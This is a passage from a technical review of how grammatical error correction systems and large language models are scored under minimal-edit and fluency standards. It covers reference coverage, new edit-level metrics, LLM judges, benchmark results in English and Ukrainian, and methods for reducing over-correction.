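where coverage is the probability that the references contain a given valid correction. Suppose a system is 80% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 70% chance of finding a valid correction, but coverage is only 25%. If it edits, its chance of a match is 0.7 × 0.25, or 17.5%. If it leaves the phrase alone, its chance is 20%.

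F0.5 strengthens the incentive because it weights precision more than recall. For a system that already scores 69.5, a correction needs about a 56% chance of being in the references to raise the expected score. A correction that is certainly valid but has only a 50% chance of being in the references would not raise it.

The systems of the time corrected cautiously. In "This is especially to people who are overseas", one official annotator wrote *especially true for* and the other *especially relevant to*. Three systems changed *to* to *for*, two made other small changes and the rest left the sentence as it was. None added the missing adjective. Choshen and Abend report that systems often made an order of magnitude fewer corrections than people. Sakaguchi and colleagues found a smaller gap, with about 1.4 changes per sentence in the 2014 systems' outputs and two in the most conservative human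 corrections. Scoring is not the only possible cause of this caution, since a weak system may leave a difficult phrase alone because it cannot produce a good correction.

Sakaguchi and colleagues had been more optimistic about adding references. They collected ten fluent rewrites for each of 20 sentences and found that systems' GLEU scores levelled off at about four references. They took this to mean that four references covered most of the possible changes. But scores also level off when many corrections remain uncovered and each is rare, because each new reference then adds little. Choshen and Abend's estimates support this second explanation.

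They also argue that asking for fluency makes coverage worse, because a sentence has more fluent rewrites than grammatical repairs. Their estimate of 1,351 corrections doesn't measure how much worse coverage gets, because it comes from an instruction close to the minimal standard. However, the low agreement between experts' fluent rewrites is consistent with their argument.

More references also help less than they could because M2 compares the whole sentence with one annotator's edits. An example is the output "Social media is playing a vital role in our lives today". One of Bryant and Ng's annotators had changed the verb to *is playing*, and several others had dropped *important*, but nobody had made exactly these two edits. Even with all ten references, the output has at best one matched and one unmatched edit, for an F0.5 of 56. A scorer that compared each edit with any of the references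 would give this output a perfect score, but it could also accept a singular subject from one annotator with a plural verb from another.

### Sorting edits by where they occur

Ye and colleagues' CLEME2.0 still scores outputs against references but splits the false positives into two groups. It divides the source, the output and the references into aligned segments, then checks whether the reference also changes each segment that the system changed. The paper's example is a learner's sentence about people "diagonosed out with certain genetic disease", which ends "should we disclose this result to our relatives?"

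| Category | Reference | System | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Changes the segment | Makes the same change | *disease* → *diseases* |
| Wrong-correction | Changes the segment | Makes a different change | *diagonosed out* → *diagnosed out* (reference: *diagnosed*) |
| Under-correction | Changes the segment | Makes no change | None here |
| Over-correction | Makes no change | Changes the segment | *this result* → *the results*; *our* → *their* |

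The scores for hits, wrong-corrections and under-corrections are shares of the segments that the reference changes, so they add up to 1. The over-correction score is the share of the system's edits that fall where the reference makes no change. If every edit counts equally, the scores in the example are 0.5 for hits, 0.5 for wrong-corrections, 0 for under-corrections and 0.5 for over-corrections.

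This gives a developer more information than a single F0.5, but the categories describe where an edit falls, not whether it is valid. *Everyday habit* would be a wrong-correction because the reference has *daily*. *The results* and *their* are both over-corrections, although Ye and colleagues say the first leaves the meaning unchanged and the second introduces a significant error.

They try to separate such cases by weighting each edit. One method replaces a segment of the source with the system's version and uses a language model to measure how much the sentence's closeness to the reference changes. The edit's weight is the size of that change, whether the sentence gets closer or further away. In the example, the harmless *the results* gets 0.019 and the harmful *their* gets 0.021. The other method prompts Llama-2-7B, a small language model, to rate each edit's importance from 1 to 5, and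 the two edits get 4 and 5 respectively. Neither method separates them by much.

The categories also depend on annotators agreeing about where the errors are. Choshen and Abend tested this with a looser measure, which counts an output as a match if it changes the same words as a reference, even if it changes them differently. With ten references, their perfect corrector matched a reference only 54% of the time. Much of what CLEME2.0 counts as over-correction could therefore be changes that another annotator would have made.

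The Cambridge system's results show how large this effect can be. For the same output, CLEME2.0 classes 47% of the edits as over-corrections when it must match the whole sentence to one annotator's corrections, but 35% when it can match each segment to those of either of the two official annotators.

Ye and colleagues combine the four parts into an overall score, using weights they chose to match human rankings of systems. In the version that counts edits over the whole test set, over-correction has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.45 for hits. This may be because over-correction includes both harmless and harmful edits, so how much a system over-corrects is a poor measure of its quality. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the four scores help people understand a system's weaknesses.

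### Judging whether an edit is valid

Zhan and colleagues' JELV, short for Judge of Edit-Level Validity, assesses each edit that doesn't match the reference. In their example, the source sentence is "They can build a day habit to eat less salt to avoid hypertension," and the system changes *a day* to *an everyday* and inserts *and thus* before *to avoid*. JELV puts each unmatched edit into its own copy of the sentence, with everything else as in the reference, so that other mistakes can't affect the verdict. It accepts *everyday*, which then counts as a true positive, and rejects *and thus*. The sentence's F0.5 rises from 0 to 56.

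To count as valid under JELV, an edit must leave the text grammatical, preserve or clarify its meaning, and make it read more smoothly. The last requirement makes fluency part of the definition of validity, so an optional improvement such as *foster* can earn full credit even though the minimal standard would count it as unnecessary. A score based on JELV therefore cannot be used to decide which standard a system should follow.

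To test the method, Zhan and colleagues assembled 2,797 pairs of sentences that differ by one edit, and labelled 1,459 of the edits valid and 1,338 invalid. For the 1,118 pairs from CoNLL-2014, three experts judged each edit in up to two independent rounds, then discussed the remaining disagreements. For the 844 pairs from a collection of revised essays, one expert checked earlier judgments of whether each revision was an improvement. The other 835 pairs came from JFLEG's references, and the researchers accepted these edits, 57% of all those labelled valid, without checking them.

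The first version of JELV uses three large language models (LLMs) in sequence. DeepSeek-V3 gives a verdict with a short explanation, GPT-4o reviews it, and Qwen-Max makes the final decision. Accuracy against the human labels rises from 84% after the first model to 91% after the third. Most of the remaining disagreements involve subtle changes, such as replacing *help build* with *foster*, which experts also need to discuss.

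Running three LLMs on every edit takes a lot of computation, so the team used their judgments to train a smaller classifier, which computes the metric. They took 12,416 training pairs from Bryant and Ng's extended references, and the LLMs rejected 6,630 of them. According to the paper, these edits came from human annotators, so the LLMs rejected more than half of their corrections. Some may have been rejected only because they don't fit the rest of another annotator's sentence, and others because they are correct but don't make the sentence more fluent. The high rejection rate is still a reason not to treat the LLMs' judgments as a simple test of whether an edit is valid.

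The classifier's accuracy is 79%, and human labels mark 85% of the edits it accepts as valid. Since about half of the labelled edits are valid, these results imply that it accepts about 72% of valid edits and 14% of invalid ones. If only a third of a system's unmatched edits were valid, only about 73% of the edits the classifier accepted would be valid, and the rest would be wrongly counted as true positives.

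Zhan and colleagues also used the classifier to add references to training data. Four LLMs wrote alternative corrections for 38,692 sentences, and the classifier cut them from an average of 11.5 per sentence to 3.9. Retraining on the larger set raised the M2 score of the strongest of eight systems from 72.7 to 73.1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote some of the alternatives and also supplied verdicts used to train the classifier. If these models tend to produce the same phrasings, the classifier is likely to accept them.

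Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 cases in which GPT-4o, after additional training on learners' texts, had corrected something differently from the reference. Two other LLMs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether GPT-4o's correction was better, the reference was better or both were equally valid. When the two LLMs disagreed, two people with experience of GEC annotation decided, without knowing which system had produced the correction.

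Overall, GPT-4o's correction won in 35.6% of cases and the reference in 26.2%, with the other 38.2% equally valid. The paper's main claim is that 73.8% of the differing corrections were therefore at least as good as the reference. But subtracting the models' joint verdicts from the totals shows that the models and the people judged quite differently:

| Who decided | Share of all cases | GPT-4o better | Equally valid | Reference better |
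|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both LLMs, in agreement | 64% | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| People | 36% | 13% | 69% | 18% |

GPT-4o's lead over the references comes entirely from the LLM judges. The human judges called most of their cases equal and preferred the reference slightly more often in the rest. They saw only the disputed cases, which were probably the closest, so the two rows don't fairly compare the two kinds of judge. Labib and colleagues report 82% agreement between the LLMs and human experts, so a substantial number of the verdicts made without a human judge could be wrong.

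Labib and colleagues argue that requiring two models to agree reduces the risk that one model's biases will affect the result. That works only if the models have different biases. In the same paper, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have very similar strengths and weaknesses across error types, with a rank correlation of 0.947, which Labib and colleagues attribute to similar designs and training. The same explanation would apply to Claude and DeepSeek, although they were judges rather than correctors.

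The comparison also measures preference rather than validity. GPT-4o's correction could be acceptable even when the reference was better, so 26.2% is not an estimate of how often it was wrong. And because GPT-4o was further trained on minimally edited texts from the BEA-2019 competition, the result is little help in estimating how many unmatched edits would be valid if a model rewrote sentences more freely.

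## How do large language models score under each standard?

Before 2023, researchers usually built GEC systems by *fine-tuning* a model, which means training it further on thousands of pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. Such a system learns the annotators' habits along with the grammar. A general-purpose LLM doesn't need this training. The user writes a *prompt*, an instruction such as "Fix the errors in this sentence", perhaps with a few example corrections, and the model returns its own version. A prompt this short doesn't specify which standard to follow.

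### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

*Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on all three English benchmarks. *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* (Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2023) tested another version of GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4 on two of them. Davis and colleagues (2024) tested ten models, seven of them open-source. The table compares some of their results with those of T5 large, a fine-tuned system that Fang and colleagues trained. The prompts for the GPT models included one to four example corrections.

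| System | Tested by | CoNLL-2014 (F0.5) | BEA-2019 (F0.5) | JFLEG (GLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 large, fine-tuned | Fang and colleagues, 2023 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| ChatGPT | Fang and colleagues, 2023 | 53.2 | 37.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Coyne and colleagues, 2023 | – | 49.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | Coyne and colleagues, 2023 | – | 52.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Davis and colleagues, 2024 | 57.2 | – | 62.5 |

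The GPT models trail T5 by about 10 to 34 points on the two minimal-edit benchmarks but match or slightly beat it on JFLEG. GPT-4 scored 65.0 on JFLEG, which was the highest score Coyne and colleagues knew of and is above the 62.4 that a human reference gets when scored against the other three.

The GPT models lost points because of low precision. On BEA-2019, ChatGPT made 70% of the reference edits, slightly more than T5's 67%. But only 34% of ChatGPT's edits matched the reference, compared with 73% of T5's. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern of higher recall and lower precision in German and Chinese.

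Some of the unmatched edits were valid. When Fang and colleagues rescored the CoNLL-2014 outputs with Bryant and Ng's ten sets of corrections, ChatGPT's F0.5 rose by 18.5 points to 71.7, within a point of the average human corrector. T5's rose by 14.4 points to 81.2. The official references had probably missed more valid corrections from ChatGPT than from the other systems, which would account for about four points of ChatGPT's original 13.6-point deficit to T5. Extra references raise any system's score, and a low-scoring system has more room to gain, but a small fine-tuned model that had tied with ChatGPT on the official references gained only 13.7 points.

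Fang and colleagues also had three postgraduate students who had studied abroad assess corrections of the 50 longest, 50 shortest and 50 medium-length sentences from CoNLL-2014. The corrections came from ChatGPT, T5, GECToR (a second fine-tuned system) and the free version of Grammarly. The students rated fluency from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no on whether the system had kept to minimal edits, whether it had over-corrected and whether it had under-corrected.

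ChatGPT's corrections were the most fluent at every sentence length. It strayed furthest from minimal edits, especially in short sentences, and over-corrected most. It also left the fewest errors uncorrected, although it missed more as sentences got longer. Three students are too few to settle small differences between systems. Fang and colleagues defined over-correction as producing correct results beyond those in the reference, so this measure counts optional improvements and alternative repairs, not harm. Coyne and colleagues, however, found that the GPT models occasionally did harm by changing a sentence's meaning or expanding a fragment with new material.

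Davis and colleagues used the prompt to try to prevent rewriting. In their most detailed version, they wrote "Change as few words as possible" and told the model not to rephrase anything already grammatical. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.2 on CoNLL-2014, 12 points below the best fine-tuned system they cite.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the BEA-2019 development set varied by error type. Its F0.5 was 77 for spelling and 57 for noun number, but only about 25 for replacing a wrong noun or verb. Word choice errors have more possible corrections, so the low scores reflect both poor corrections and good ones that differ from the annotator's.

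### What a high JFLEG score means

These results suggest that GPT models do badly under the minimal standard, but they do well under the fluency standard only with some prompts. Coyne and colleagues tested ten prompts on the JFLEG development set, without example corrections. GPT-4 scored 60.1 with the best one, which asked for a corrected version with "all grammatical and spelling errors fixed", or a copy of the sentence if it had no errors. It scored 24.5 with "Make this sound more fluent".

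The uncorrected sentences of the JFLEG test set score 40.5 GLEU, so asking GPT-4 for fluency was probably worse by this metric than leaving the text alone. GPT-3.5 also did worst with this prompt, at 31.4.

JFLEG's annotators worked conservatively, so the output of a model that recasts every sentence shares few n-grams with their references, even if it reads well. The GPT models' high JFLEG scores therefore come from moderate correction and are not evidence of how good their free rewrites are, because none of the three English benchmarks has references that resemble free rewrites.

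### Models of 2026

Later models are far more capable, but with a plain prompt they don't score much better on the minimal-edit benchmarks. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven models, including a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, with almost the same prompt that had worked best for Coyne and colleagues. They gave the models no examples and one sentence at a time.

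| Model, plain prompt | CoNLL-2014 (F0.5) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2 |
| *Best fine-tuned single model cited* | *70.3* |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1-Pro were the strongest OpenAI and Google models in the test, but both scored below Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below ChatGPT in 2023, which reached 51.7 without examples. The comparison with ChatGPT is loose because Fang and colleagues asked it to keep the sentence structure as far as possible. Karpo and Chernodub ran each test only once, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

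The results on BEA-2019 are similar. Subtracting the gains that Karpo and Chernodub report for better prompts gives scores of about 56 for both Gemini 3.1-Pro and Qwen3-8B. GPT-4 scored 52.8 in 2023 when given two examples, and the best fine-tuned single model scores 78.7.

Like ChatGPT before them, most of the models had high recall but low precision. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. On the BEA-2019 development set, 58% of its edits matched the reference, compared with less than 45% for several other models, and it made 51% of the reference edits. Opus got the best score partly because it changed less, and F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall.

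### The same metric on three benchmarks

The contrast between CoNLL-2014 and JFLEG scores could be partly due to the metrics. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it uses ERRANT on several English datasets, including CWEB-G, which has fewer errors than BEA-2019 or JFLEG. Goto and colleagues gave open models four examples and the detailed minimal-edit instruction from Davis and colleagues. The table shows precision, recall and F0.5 for the models' ordinary outputs, without the paper's proposed remedy.

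| Model | CWEB-G | BEA-2019 | JFLEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 / 64 / **33** | 58 / 64 / **60** | 73 / 65 / **71** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 / 62 / **23** | 52 / 62 / **54** | 66 / 60 / **64** |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 / 54 / **39** | 55 / 63 / **56** | 77 / 59 / **73** |
| A model fine-tuned for GEC | 43 / 47 / **44** | 76 / 65 / **73** | 74 / 60 / **71** |

Fine-tuning gives an advantage of 13 points or more on BEA-2019, but on JFLEG, Gemma and Qwen do about as well as the fine-tuned model. So the contrast that researchers found in 2023 doesn't depend on GLEU.

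But the columns differ in more than the standard. Annotators edited both CWEB-G and BEA-2019 sparingly, yet Gemma's precision on CWEB-G is half its precision on BEA-2019, with the same recall. The fine-tuned model's precision also falls, from 76% on BEA-2019 to 43% on CWEB-G. This is probably because a model makes some unneeded changes to any text, and these form a larger share of its edits when there are few real errors. Davis and colleagues likewise found that LLMs did better on texts by beginners and intermediate learners than on texts by advanced learners and native speakers. JFLEG's sentences need many corrections, so a model would probably have higher precision on them even if the references were minimal.

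Some of the measured over-correction comes from chat phrases such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence", which Goto and colleagues count as over-correction because they end up in the output and the scorer treats them as edits. These phrases may explain why Llama 3.1 has a respectable F0.5 of 64 on JFLEG but a GLEU of only 36, lower than that of the uncorrected text. ERRANT may count an added phrase as one unmatched edit, while in GLEU every added word creates n-grams that the reference lacks. In 2023, Coyne and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added similar remarks, such as "There are no errors in this sentence", with some prompts.

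### One corpus with both standards

Isolating the effect of the standard requires both kinds of reference for the same sentences, which the Ukrainian corpus UA-GEC provides. In *UA-GEC*, Syvokon and Nahorna (2021) collected 20,715 sentences by native and non-native speakers, ranging from chats to formal writing. Professional proofreaders corrected them for grammar, spelling, punctuation and fluency. Grammarly's *UA-GEC* (2021), the online home of the corpus, offers one version with only the grammatical corrections and another that includes the fluency corrections.

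*The UNLP 2023 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction for Ukrainian* (Syvokon and Romanyshyn, 2023) describes a competition with two tracks that used a later, larger edition of the corpus. In the grammar-only track, systems had to correct grammar, spelling and punctuation. The other track added fluency errors, which the organisers define as calques (phrases translated word for word from another language), words in the wrong style, repetitions, and anything else that sounds unnatural to a native speaker. The organisers separated the tracks because they considered fluency errors more subjective and therefore harder to correct.

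Both tracks use the ERRANT scorer and nearly the same test set of about 1,270 sentences. The grammar-only references contain 1,081 annotations, and the fluency references contain 1,423, or 32% more. Three teams entered both tracks with a total of four systems, all of them fine-tuned models.

| System | Grammar only: precision / recall / F0.5 | With fluency: precision / recall / F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
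| QC-NLP, first system | 77 / 61 / **73.1** | 73 / 53 / **68.1** |
| UA-GEC baseline | 79 / 51 / **70.7** | 73 / 44 / **64.7** |
| QC-NLP, second system | 72 / 63 / **70.3** | 70 / 54 / **66.0** |
| WebSpellChecker | 73 / 48 / **66.0** | 81 / 41 / **67.7** |

All four systems have lower recall under the fluency standard, by 6 to 9 percentage points, and three have lower F0.5 scores. The organisers had expected this standard to be harder. A fine-tuned LLM later did better. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) chose the fluency track because it covers more of the difficult errors, and their version of Llama 2 scored 74.1, slightly above the best grammar-only score.

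In *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested 11 commercial models on the grammar-only track. With a plain English prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.3, Gemini 3.1-Pro 44.0 and GPT-5.4 40.2. All scored higher than GPT-3.5, which got 27.4 in another team's 2024 test, but far below the best fine-tuned model's 73.1.

Judging from its precision and recall, GPT-5.4 matched roughly 650 reference edits, about as many as the winning system's 636. But it also made about 1,100 unmatched edits, while the winner made 192.

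Karpo and Chernodub didn't enter the prompted models in the fluency track, so we don't know how much the fluency standard would have raised their scores. The annotation counts allow a rough upper limit. If all 342 annotations added by the fluency references matched GPT-5.4's edits, they would account for less than a third of its unmatched edits, leaving more than 750. Precision would rise from 37% to about 56%, and F0.5 to about 59, which is close to the lowest score in the fluency track. This estimate assumes that the fluency version keeps the grammatical corrections unchanged. Some of the remaining edits may still be valid, since each sentence has only two annotators.

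The Ukrainian study also shows what some of the unmatched edits were. Four of the recurring patterns account for roughly 136 of them:

- about 49 changed one kind of dash to another;
- about 40 changed the punctuation of dialogue from quotation marks to dashes, although both are acceptable;
- about 30 replaced an acceptable word with a more literary one, such as a verb meaning "is located" with one meaning "is situated";
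- about 17 changed the form of a preposition, which in Ukrainian depends on the neighbouring sounds.

The first two patterns make up about two thirds of the total and concern typographic conventions rather than grammar or fluency. A model can therefore over-correct heavily without rewriting much. Karpo and Chernodub attribute the patterns to habits the models learned from English, but that explanation is untested and doesn't fit every case. Using dashes for dialogue, for example, is a Ukrainian convention, and the models applied it where the writer had a choice.

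MultiGEC-2025 extended the two tracks to twelve European languages and used GLEU as the metric. Karpo and Chernodub report that on the minimal track for Ukrainian, the winning team's fine-tuned Gemma 2 scored 79.6, while Llama 3.1 with a one-example prompt scored 68.0. Kovalchuk, Romanyshyn and Ivaniuk (2025) note in *Introducing OmniGEC* that the second-best entry was also a fine-tuned LLM. So LLMs can do well under a minimal standard if they are trained on minimally corrected text.

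Kovalchuk and colleagues also prompted for minimal corrections to create training data, and human annotators found fluency corrections in only 7–9% of the examples. The low precision of prompted models might suggest more rewriting than that, but the figure excludes other unnecessary changes, such as the dashes.

### Why do the models rewrite?

Researchers have proposed several causes but tested few of them directly. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, name two. In its first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text, so it tends to produce likely, fluent wording. *Instruction tuning*, a later stage that teaches it to carry out users' requests, gives it more freedom in how it responds. Both are plausible, but the paper doesn't isolate the effect of either.

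Davis and colleagues' results suggest that these two causes are not enough by themselves. All seven of their open models were instruction-tuned, yet several changed too little. On a set of essays by intermediate learners, Flan-T5 had a precision of 62% and a recall of 21%, and OPT-IML had 56% and 18%. The much larger Llama 2 had 30% and 43%. The smaller models may have missed errors because they were weaker rather than more restrained. A direct test would compare the same model before and after instruction tuning, but neither Davis and colleagues nor Staruch and colleagues made that comparison.

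Staruch and colleagues did test how the mix of training examples affects a model that they fine-tuned for GEC. They trained Gemma 2 on three versions of the same data and scored it on the BEA-2019 development set:

| Sentences with errors in the training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| 65–69% | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| About 40% | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |

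The model left text unchanged more often as the number of correct sentences in its training data increased. A model trained only on sentences that need correction learns to change its input. General instruction tuning might have a similar effect if most of its editing examples change the text, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

The effect of the prompt is the best-tested explanation. GPT-4's JFLEG scores varied widely with the prompt's wording. When Karpo and Chernodub translated their plain instruction into Ukrainian, every commercial model except the two Claude models lost between 1 and 6 points because it made more unmatched edits. The translation asked for the same thing, so how precisely the prompt defined the task doesn't fully explain the difference.

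Clearer instructions did not close the gap for the older models that Davis and colleagues tested. They can have a much greater effect on 2026 models. For example, detailed Ukrainian rules raised GPT-5.4's precision from 37% to 57% with no loss of recall. Vague prompts are therefore a large part of the problem for recent models, though this result doesn't explain why a model without clear instructions tends to make more changes.

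Staruch and colleagues found by accident that a model may correct text even when nobody asks it to. GEC datasets put spaces around punctuation marks, and the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to restore normal spacing in sentences that annotators had already corrected. This was the model's only task, but it made other changes in 6–8% of the sentences. For example, it deleted the second *and* in "to a cafe and and I drank a drink".

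In a manual check of 284 changed sentences from each of three datasets, 72–81% of the changes were necessary corrections that the human annotators had missed. Another 10–13% either failed to fix the mistake or added a new one. The prompt didn't ask for correction, so a vague request for correction can't have caused the changes.

Karpo and Chernodub suggest another cause, that models trained to reason before answering overinterpret the task. Their evidence is that none of the three GPT-5 models beat the older GPT-4.1-mini on the Ukrainian track. But these models differ in many other ways, and the study didn't vary the amount of reasoning within one model. In the English tests, Gemini 3.1-Pro ran at a low reasoning setting and GPT-5.4 at medium, and their CoNLL-2014 scores were almost identical.

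## Can language models be held to minimal edits, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried five ways of making LLMs edit less. Karpo and Chernodub wrote better prompts. Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned models on more sentences that need no correction. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction*, trained models to prefer good edits to bad ones. Goto and colleagues kept only the edits that recurred in several outputs. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, encouraged over-correction and then filtered the result with a second model.

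The table gives precision, recall and F0.5 on the BEA-2019 test set.

| Remedy | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, several sentences per request | Gemini 3.1-Pro | 53 / 74 / **56** | 82 / 66 / **78.3** |
| Error-free sentences last in training | Gemma 2 27B | not reported | 82 / 67 / **78.7** |
| Preference training on the edited words | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 75 / 69 / **73.4** | 78 / 68 / **75.9** |
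| Voting over eight outputs | Qwen3-8B | 55 / 63 / **56.3** | 74 / 54 / **68.7** |
| Over-correction, then filtering | GPT-3.5, then T5 | 52 / 69 / **54.6** | 78 / 68 / **75.7** |

Gemini's starting scores and final recall can be calculated from other figures that Karpo and Chernodub report. Precision rises and recall falls in all four comparisons, by 1 to 9 points.

### Prompting

Karpo and Chernodub began with the plain prompt and added to it step by step. These are Claude Opus 4.6's results on the BEA-2019 development set, where scores run about 15 points lower than on the test set:

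| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 |
| Minimal-edit rule | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| Rule and 25 error types | 67.9 | 33.9 | 56.6 |
| Rule and eight examples | 66.1 | 40.6 | 58.8 |
| Rule, examples and error types | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 |
| The same, with 15 sentences per request | 69.8 | 39.6 | 60.5 |

Under the minimal-edit rule, the model had to make the smallest possible edits and could not paraphrase or change the style. The rule lowered recall by 6 to 22 points across the seven models. F0.5 still rose by 1 to 11 points for six of them, because it weights precision more heavily than recall. Opus lost 20 points of recall, and its F0.5 did not rise. The rule doesn't define what counts as an error, so a model that follows it may also leave real errors uncorrected.

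The eight examples, two of which needed no correction, came from the BEA-2019 training data and restored some of the lost recall for six of the seven models. Karpo and Chernodub also listed ERRANT's 25 error types to show the models which edits were allowed. Adding this list to the examples helped only Opus and Gemini 3.1-Pro and slightly lowered the other models' scores. One reason may be that the list rules out very little. It includes "wrong verb choice", illustrated by *ambulate* → *walk*, which a model could use to justify many changes of style.

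Putting several sentences in one request, or *batching*, normally saves time and money. Karpo and Chernodub found that it also made most of the models more cautious. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time, 43% in batches of 15 and 51% in batches of 120. Its recall fell from 52% to 45% and then 38%. The three strongest models did best with batches of 15, but their F0.5 scores were only 1 to 2 points higher than with single sentences.

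Larger batches also lowered every model's Scribendi score, an automatic measure of fluency. Gemini's fell from 0.54 with single sentences to 0.35 in batches of 120. A sentence scores 1 if a language model rates the output as more fluent than the source and the two are similar, 0 if nothing changed, and −1 otherwise. The average therefore drops whenever a model leaves more sentences unchanged, even if they were already correct. The fall in recall is clearer evidence that Gemini missed more errors.

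Karpo and Chernodub conjecture, but did not test, that a model has a limited amount of attention to spread over its input, so in a large batch it has enough only for the obvious errors. Their results for two models fit this poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed slightly more words per sentence in batches of 120 than in single sentences, and its recall rose from 36% to 41%. Gemini 3 Flash changed about the same amount at every batch size.

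In the last step, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 revised the prompts with occasional guidance from the researchers. It looked for the error types that lowered the score most, proposed one new rule or example at a time, and kept the change only if both the development score and performance on the targeted error type improved. The team tried about 100 prompts per model.

For Gemini, the agent replaced the 25 error types with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone. It also allowed only a few punctuation changes and added the line "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake." Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 78.3 on the BEA-2019 test set with this prompt, compared with 72.9 with the 25 types. The team had developed the prompt on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, so a prompt tuned on the stronger model might score higher.

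### Fine-tuning

Staruch and colleagues found that a model edits less when its training data contains more correct sentences. Their best method also changes the order of the examples in the final stage of training. The model is trained first only on sentences with errors, and then only on sentences without any, for which the right answer is always to copy the input.

The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, controls how cautious the model becomes. The table shows four settings for Gemma 2 9B on the development sets of BEA-2019 and JFLEG:

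| Learning rate in the last part | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | JFLEG (GLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 65.1 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 73.5 | 50.1 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 76.7 | 43.5 | 66.6 | 56.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 78.9 | 31.8 | 60.9 | 52.9 |

At the best setting for F0.5, the JFLEG score drops by less than a point. But the method is very sensitive to this setting, and raising it from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ lowers recall by 12 points. Staruch and colleagues say that each new model or dataset needs its own tuning. They did not retune for the 27B model, and they suspect that it became too cautious. It beat the 9B model on BEA-2019, by 78.7 to 77.4, but was slightly behind on CoNLL-2014.

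Some of this caution may come from the missed corrections that Llama 3.1 70B found in the annotators' references. Staruch and colleagues trained three models with and without the affected sentences, and including them lowered recall by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The effect is small, but it means a model can learn to overlook the errors that annotators overlooked. The final models were trained on versions of these sentences that Llama had repaired.

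Liang and colleagues used *preference training*, which shows a model a better and a worse answer and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. They first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and had it produce several corrections of each training sentence. They then used the human reference as the better answer and the output furthest from it as the worse one.

For "He might be wanted to guard the national image", for example, the better answer has *might want* and the worse one has *could be wanted*. The rest of the two sentences is identical. Ordinary preference training gives every word the same weight, so the few words that differ may have little influence. Liang and colleagues therefore weight the words when they compute how likely the model is to produce a correction y of a source x:

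log π(y | x) = Σ wₖ log π(yₖ | x, earlier words of y)

For Llama 2 7B, the weight wₖ is 1 for a word that the two answers share, 8 for the first word of a span where they differ, and 4 for each remaining word in that span. The first word has the highest weight because the model generates text from left to right, and a wrong start tends to lead to further mistakes.

With Mistral 7B, this raised F0.5 on BEA-2019 from 73.4 to 75.9, while ordinary preference training reached only 73.5. With Llama 2 7B, over-corrections fell from 1,441 to 1,111, and missed corrections rose only from 1,918 to 1,945. But the precision figures imply that the model also made about 200 fewer matched edits, a larger loss than the rise in missed corrections suggests. The two figures probably differ because the test set has five references per sentence and the scorer uses the most favourable one. If one annotator also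 left a phrase alone, a correction that the model no longer makes may not count as missed.

When Liang and colleagues instead used the uncorrected source as the worse answer in each preference pair, Llama's precision on BEA-2019 fell to 34% and its recall rose to 70%. The training had taught the model to change sentences rather than leave them alone. This is direct evidence that preference training can cause over-correction, although nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows whether those models learned from similar pairs.

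### Voting

Goto and colleagues use a method that needs no training. A model corrects the same sentence eight times, with enough randomness for the outputs to differ. ERRANT extracts the edits from each output, and a program then applies to the source only the edits found in a minimum number of outputs. A missing article or a wrong verb ending has few possible corrections, so these edits tend to recur. Rewrites vary more, so the program discards them, along with any chat phrases the model adds.

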